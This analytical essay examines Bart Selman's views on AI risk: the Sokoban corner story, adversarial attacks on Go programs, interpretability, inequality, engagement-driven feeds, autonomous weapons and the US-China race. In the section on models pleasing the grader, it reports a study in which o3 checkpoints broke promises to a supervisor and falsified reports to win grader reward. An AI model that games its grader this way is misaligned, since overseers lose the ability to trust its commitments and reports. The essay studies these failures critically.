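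Later accounts don't confirm the story. AIhub's *Bart Selman's presidential address at #AAAI2022* (2022) describes Selman presenting the program, by then named DeepSokoPlan, as a step towards machine discovery in mathematics, where each step in a long proof must also fit the one before. It does not mention corners, so Selman is the only source for the story. It is probably true in outline, since he was describing his own laboratory's work and the finding reflected poorly on the program, but he doesn't say how often the network made the mistake or which version made it.

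The combination Selman described is much better documented in Go, where other people can check it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not good at Go in general. Its main trick was to get KataGo to build a circular group of stones and then surround the group. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs unaided, and extra training against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness.

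### Perry's reading of the corner

Perry suggested using the corner to illustrate the alignment problem by imagining that people found pushing boxes into corners morally abhorrent. Selman liked the idea and said that moral truths can be as obvious to us as corners are. He also said the example is a warning that a system may pass its final test in ways nobody expected.

The comparison illustrates well how rarely people think to spell out what is obvious to them, but it makes the overall problem look easier than it is. A box in the wrong corner loses the puzzle, so the program's objective penalizes the mistake and better training should remove it. If a system breaks a moral rule, a danger Selman also raised, its objective may not penalize it, in which case more training on that objective won't help. A closer parallel would be a puzzle with spare boxes, which the program could win with some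 of them in the forbidden corners.

Sokoban is also an easier case because the program produces a complete plan before anybody acts on it. In the follow-up, Feng and colleagues argued that people could inspect such plans for safety and for agreement with human values, even though a deep network had guided the search. This is an advantage over a system that acts without a complete plan, but it helps only if the person checking can foresee what the plan will do. That is easy with boxes on a grid and much harder with, say, a plan for running a company.

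### Do translation programs understand anything?

Selman's other example in the interview was machine translation. He said a network could turn English into good French or Chinese without understanding the text at all. He expected some researchers to object that the network must understand something deep down, but he thought they would find that it "understands next to nothing".

Good translations cannot settle this by themselves. In a 2026 episode of Quanta's *The Joy of Why*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called AI an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and argued that researchers still lack adequate ways to measure it. As a warning, she cited a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to small movements by its questioners. It failed when they did not know the answer. Selman's corner experiment similarly changes the situation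 to check whether the apparent knowledge still holds.

Researchers can also look inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same internal features, representing smallness and the idea of an opposite, were active in all three languages, while other features handled the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features, the model gave a synonym instead. So the model was using something like the concept of smallness, separate from any one language's word for it.

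This evidence makes "next to nothing" hard to defend for general language models, which now do a lot of translation. It is weaker evidence about the systems Selman had in mind in 2021, which were usually trained only on pairs of sentences. It also doesn't show that a model understands smallness the way a person who has picked up small things does. But Selman claimed that the network had merely found a clever transformation from one string of words to another, and a transformation that uses shared concepts is a large part of what people normally mean by understanding a sentence.

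Selman's view may have softened. On Artificial Intelligence and You in 2023, he discussed how much language models might really understand and described his experiments in getting ChatGPT to understand geometry. In his 2024 slides, he called such models a "telescope for the human mind", which suggests he no longer saw them as mere string converters.

### Plans inside Sokoban networks

Other researchers have looked inside Sokoban-playing networks different from Selman's. These networks choose each move directly, without a separate tree search, so any planning has to happen inside the network.

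*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a search for such plans using probes, very simple programs designed to read a particular fact from a network's internal state. For every square on the board, one kind of probe predicted whether the player would step onto it again, and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would be pushed off the square, and in which direction. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed a plan. The smallest probes had only 160 adjustable numbers, too few to do much computation of their own, and the researchers compared them with probes that were given only the picture of the board.

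A plan that can be read from the network's internal state might still have no effect on its moves. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tested this by changing the internal state and observing what the player did. Changing the planned directions of the boxes strongly affected the player's moves, while changing the player's own planned directions affected them mildly. When two plans were equally good, the researchers could make the network stick to either one. When they steered it towards a worse plan and then stopped interfering, it usually found and followed a better one.

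This is much more than matching boards with moves. Still, a network can have real plans and also have gaps in its knowledge. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) studies how a network of this type builds its plans. That network had trained on 900,000 puzzles for two billion steps, and it still failed on a larger board with a zig-zag layout. Nobody has published a similar study of Selman's network, although it would be a good way to test the corner story. Researchers could try to use a probe to read, for each square, whether a box there would be stuck for good, then check whether the probe still worked for a corner the network had never seen.

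## Which dangers did Selman name, and what did Selman propose to do about them?

Selman told Perry in the Future of Life Institute interview that the concentration of wealth was the biggest short-term risk of AI. He said companies with the best AI and the most data would pull ahead of everyone else, and a small group of people would collect most of the benefits. His example was a trading firm whose program reads text and follows up to a thousand market indicators at once. He granted that any technology carries this risk, but thought AI would amplify it.

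Selman had raised this worry before. In 2015 he told Ju that technology was arguably taking away more jobs than it created, and in 2017 he complained to Conn that the recent election campaign had barely mentioned technology and unemployment. He also told Conn that economic disparity was accelerating because of technology in general, and that AI was a big factor. As evidence he said that eight people, many of them technology pioneers, had as much wealth as half of humanity. That figure doesn't show how much of the concentration of wealth AI had caused.

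Next he listed cyberattacks on infrastructure, deepfakes and autonomous weapons. He had told Conn in 2017 that convincing fake video of a real person speaking might not be far off, and that the public should at least know it was possible.

Selman put existential risk last because he didn't know when it would arrive. He thought an AI system that nobody properly controlled could become a threat, but he expected more practical problems, such as AI that breaks into computer networks, to come first and take up most of our attention.

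Selman's ranking mostly reflects timing and doesn't mean that he considers inequality worse than extinction. When Perry asked about the next 50 to 100 years, Selman said that in the worst case, autonomous weapons could be as bad as nuclear weapons and might wipe out humanity. In his milder scenario for inequality, a small group might hold most of the world's resources within 20 or 30 years, while everyone else lived reasonably but with limited means.

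Before that question, Perry had combined the short-term dangers into one scenario, with extreme inequality, no agreement on weapons, and AI owners who had robots and no longer needed human labour. Selman agreed that this was about as bad as the short term could get, but expected voters in almost every country to react strongly. Perry asked whether that reaction could achieve anything once autonomous weapons had spread. Selman answered that countries would see the danger and control the weapons, which doesn't really address the question. Ordinary people have power over a ruling group partly because the economy needs their work and the army needs soldiers, and Perry's scenario removes both needs. Elections might still be enough, but Selman gave no reason to think so.

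### Training for one objective

Much of what Selman feared follows from how developers train AI systems. They choose something they can measure and train the system to score well on it. Nothing else affects the score, so, as Perry put it, the system will exploit its freedom in all the other areas people care about. Once the product proves useful and profitable, its owner has little reason to fix what the measure left out. Selman thought academic researchers had a similar problem, because a good score on the test set gets a paper published and nobody rewards the extra work of finding out what the system learned.

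Selman's main example was social media, where the measure is how long people stay online. He stressed that the algorithms used to increase it were "not particularly sophisticated". A platform shows a short video to a sample of users, then shows it to more people if many of them watch it and to fewer if they don't.

Even a rule this simple can have large effects. Suppose a platform shows a false video and an accurate one to 1,000 people each, then shows each video to five more people for every complete viewing, without checking whether it is true. If 30% finish the false video, it goes to 1,500 people in the next round. If 20% finish the accurate one, it goes to 1,000 again. After ten rounds at these rates, the false video reaches about 58,000 people per round, while the accurate one still reaches 1,000.

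Selman thought the simplicity made the problem harder to fix, since one can hardly expect a company to promote posts that nobody likes. Personalisation also hid the problem for years, because people could not see their neighbours' feeds. The companies make their money from engagement, so he saw a value alignment problem between them and society. He thought governments would have to help settle it, and did not expect a researcher with a better algorithm to solve it. He also thought social networks did a great deal of good, which makes it harder to decide what to change.

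The example is strong evidence that profit discourages correction, but weaker evidence about advanced AI. The platforms could read their own rule and change it whenever they were willing to lose some revenue, while the owner of a large deep network may not know what goal the network has learned. The argument also doesn't cover every danger Selman named. A program that breaks into a power station for a criminal is doing what its user wants, so aligning it better with that user would make things worse.

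Selman also said that alignment researchers sometimes gloss over the question of whose values a system should have, as if the work were finished once the system had the right ones. People disagree about values even within one country, often so deeply that the groups struggle to understand each other. His criticism is fair, but it matters most once developers can reliably give a system any values at all.

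### Models that learn to please the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the single-objective argument. Developers train language models with a grader, an automated process that scores each answer. A model that aims to do what its developers intend and a model that aims only for a high score will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers changed what the model believed about the grader to tell the two apart.

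They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and similar documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The conflict between grader and leadership matters because a model trained on documents about only the grader's preference may infer that the leadership shares it.

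Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

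A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their handling of conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was smaller and the results were mixed.

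This supports Selman's worry about training for a single objective. Few people would dispute that a promise to a supervisor matters, so the failure didn't come from a dispute over whose values to use. It also differs from the failure in Selman's corner story, where the network supposedly lacked a piece of knowledge. In one transcript, the late model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure, and broke its promise anyway. The released o3 also had safety training, so these figures don't measure how often it would break a promise.

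The result also bears on Selman's remedy. He agreed with Perry that developers should train for several objectives instead of one, and added that they should find out what knowledge a system relies on to meet them. More objectives would help with a social media feed, but they may not help with a model that has learned to please its grader, because it can satisfy every objective the grader checks without having any of them as a goal. His advice to look inside the system seems more promising.

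### Computing, education and regulation

Selman's largest proposal was public infrastructure for AI research. He had set it out with the computer scientist Yolanda Gil, his predecessor as AAAI president, in a plan they co-chaired, *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019). Companies had built up huge private collections of data, computers and engineers, and many professors were leaving to use them. The roadmap's answer had four parts:

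- Open platforms would offer data, software and computing power to universities, companies and government.
- A series of research challenges would add to those shared resources as teams solved them.
- National research centres would each get funding for a decade and support about 100 faculty, 200 engineers and 500 students.
- Laboratories in working settings, such as hospitals, homes and schools equipped for AI research, would give researchers access to data and expertise they could not get on a campus.

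Selman told Perry that the purpose was to keep AI development from concentrating in a few big companies. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing, data and models. The pilot resembles the first part of the plan, although others had called for something similar and companies donated some of what it offers.

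Cheap computing is an indirect remedy for inequality. It lets more people build AI tools, but it doesn't share out the profits of the companies that are already ahead. Selman told Conn that he would personally like to see the benefits shared, and left it to society to decide how. He proposed no tax or transfer when he spoke with either interviewer, which is surprising because he ranked inequality first among the dangers.

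He was more specific about researchers. AAAI had begun to ask people who submitted papers for a statement on the possible effects of their work, and Selman wanted research proposals to consider safety and fairness too. He told Conn about a student who had asked why an undergraduate should care about ethics when the employer would be responsible. A speaker replied that the person who writes the code is often the only one who knows what is in it. That is a good reason to ask researchers about the effects of their work, but those who want their papers accepted are poor judges of the harm their work might do. AAAI has since made more room for safety research at its conference, which had a special track on safe and robust AI in 2023 and one on AI alignment in 2025.

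Selman mentioned public education in several of his answers. He wanted schools to start early and teach what AI can and cannot do, so that people would stop treating it as a magic box. He probably expected too much from education, since by his own account people had become aware of what social media feeds were doing and the problem remained.

Selman used the European idea of a legal right to an explanation to show how policymakers can go wrong without technical knowledge. A machine learning system has no single true explanation for a decision, and its owner can easily produce a plausible one that doesn't mention gender or race. For example, a bank's model might reject more women because it penalises gaps in employment. The bank could then accurately cite those gaps as the reason for a rejection without revealing that the model rejects more women. A regulator would learn more by comparing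 the rejection rates of men and women.

On regulation, Selman distinguished industries by whether safety is profitable. Makers of self-driving cars want safe cars because nobody will accept dangerous ones, so he expected them to largely regulate themselves. A social network can profit from spreading false news, so it may need a rule. If the rule binds every competitor, no company is put at a disadvantage by behaving well. Finance worried him most. Trading firms keep their systems secret to protect their advantage, and could be creating risks that nobody outside knows about. He admitted that he had no good solution. Compulsory disclosure to a regulator, which would not have to publish anything, seems an obvious place to start.

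### Autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Selman wanted treaties to limit such weapons, based on the principle that a human should always take part in the decision to kill. He doubted that this principle would be simple to apply, because a defensive system may have only a fraction of a second to respond to an incoming aircraft, too little time to consult anyone, and a mistake could kill the pilot. He suggested that experts might have to examine each system and judge whether its safeguards were sufficient.

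This exception makes sense as engineering, but it weakens the treaty. Militaries can say that seconds count for almost any weapon, especially once their opponents have automated. A narrower exception, such as one for fixed missile defences, would be easier to stick to than case-by-case judgement.

Selman was hopeful because he thought an arms race in autonomous weapons was in nobody's interest. Once countries develop and sell these weapons, small groups can get them too. He pointed out that countries had managed nuclear weapons reasonably well so far, though not easily. But inspectors can look for the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons need, while an autonomous drone may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software.

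The UN talks of November 2026 severely tested Selman's hope. The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for a week. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), they agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, but the decision does not mention a legally binding one. A group of government experts is to report back in 2028. Because decisions need consensus, Russia was able to block formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

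The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the talks, called the result a significant step forward, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The campaigners' own count, in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, suggests that Selman was right about most countries. He was wrong, at least so far, about several of those with the most advanced militaries, and a treaty without them would do little to prevent an arms race. He had also called weapons a useful first exercise in agreeing on AI, because the case was fairly clear and the same channels could later be used for other risks. If weapons are the easier case, agreements on those other risks will take a long time.

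### The race between the United States and China

Selman thought competition between the two countries had the one benefit of bringing more money to AI research, including safety research, but he disliked the secrecy that came with it. The more researchers who examine a system from different angles, the better the chance of finding its faults, and he regretted that outsiders could not study AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. He said AI was "not a zero-sum game", since better healthcare developed in either country would help both.

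Selman was less relaxed about the race in his own roadmap. He and Gil listed China's planned spending among the reasons for the United States to invest, and wrote that investment would let the country "take the forefront". They were trying to persuade Washington and perhaps had to say so, but the roadmap shows how easily people who dislike the race end up using it as an argument.

Perry objected that sharing the most advanced systems would speed up the arrival of AGI and put the systems in the hands of people who might misuse them. Selman accepted the risk but replied that openness generally makes risks easier to manage, as in synthetic biology, because researchers can agree on common standards. He added that both countries were big enough to progress quickly without sharing. This second point reasonably answers the worry about speed, at least between the two countries. It doesn't answer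 the worry about misuse, because the small groups and bad actors that Selman called a global risk could not build such systems alone. Publishing a model that can break into company networks might endanger people, even though publishing AlphaZero would not. Selman's case for openness is a case for letting outsiders inspect systems, which a developer can allow without giving everyone copies.

Perry's next objection was that a country may do better by racing even if AI is not zero-sum. This is correct, and a small example shows why. Suppose two countries each choose whether to share their advances or race in secret, with these benefits:

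| | B shares | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both players gain something in every case, so the game is not zero-sum. But each gets more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3.

Selman replied that scientists compete but still share, because anyone who stops sharing stops hearing about their colleagues' latest work. This incentive works if the game is repeated. Suppose that once either country races, neither ever shares again. A country that races then gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round. Sharing is therefore worthwhile if each country expects at least one more round on average, which requires at least an even chance of another round after each one. Selman's reply holds for ordinary research, where there is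 always a next discovery and colleagues notice who has stopped sharing, but it is less convincing for secret military programmes.

Perry then asked how anyone could be persuaded to share a final invention, an AI that would make every later discovery faster than anybody else could. Its owner would never need a colleague's work again, so there would be no chance of another round and no reason to share. Selman first said that science has no endpoint, which doesn't answer the question, because the AI's owner would make the later discoveries too. He then said that a country with the best AI would still face rivals with nuclear weapons, and that one of them might decide it was "time to terminate you".

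The reply has some merit, because a leader who fears attack has a reason to reassure its rivals and could do so by sharing some of the benefits. But it assumes that the AI could not find a way to disable the rivals' weapons, and it relies on a nuclear threat, whereas Selman pictured scientists trading results. In that scenario, the rivals would also have a reason to strike before the invention is finished.
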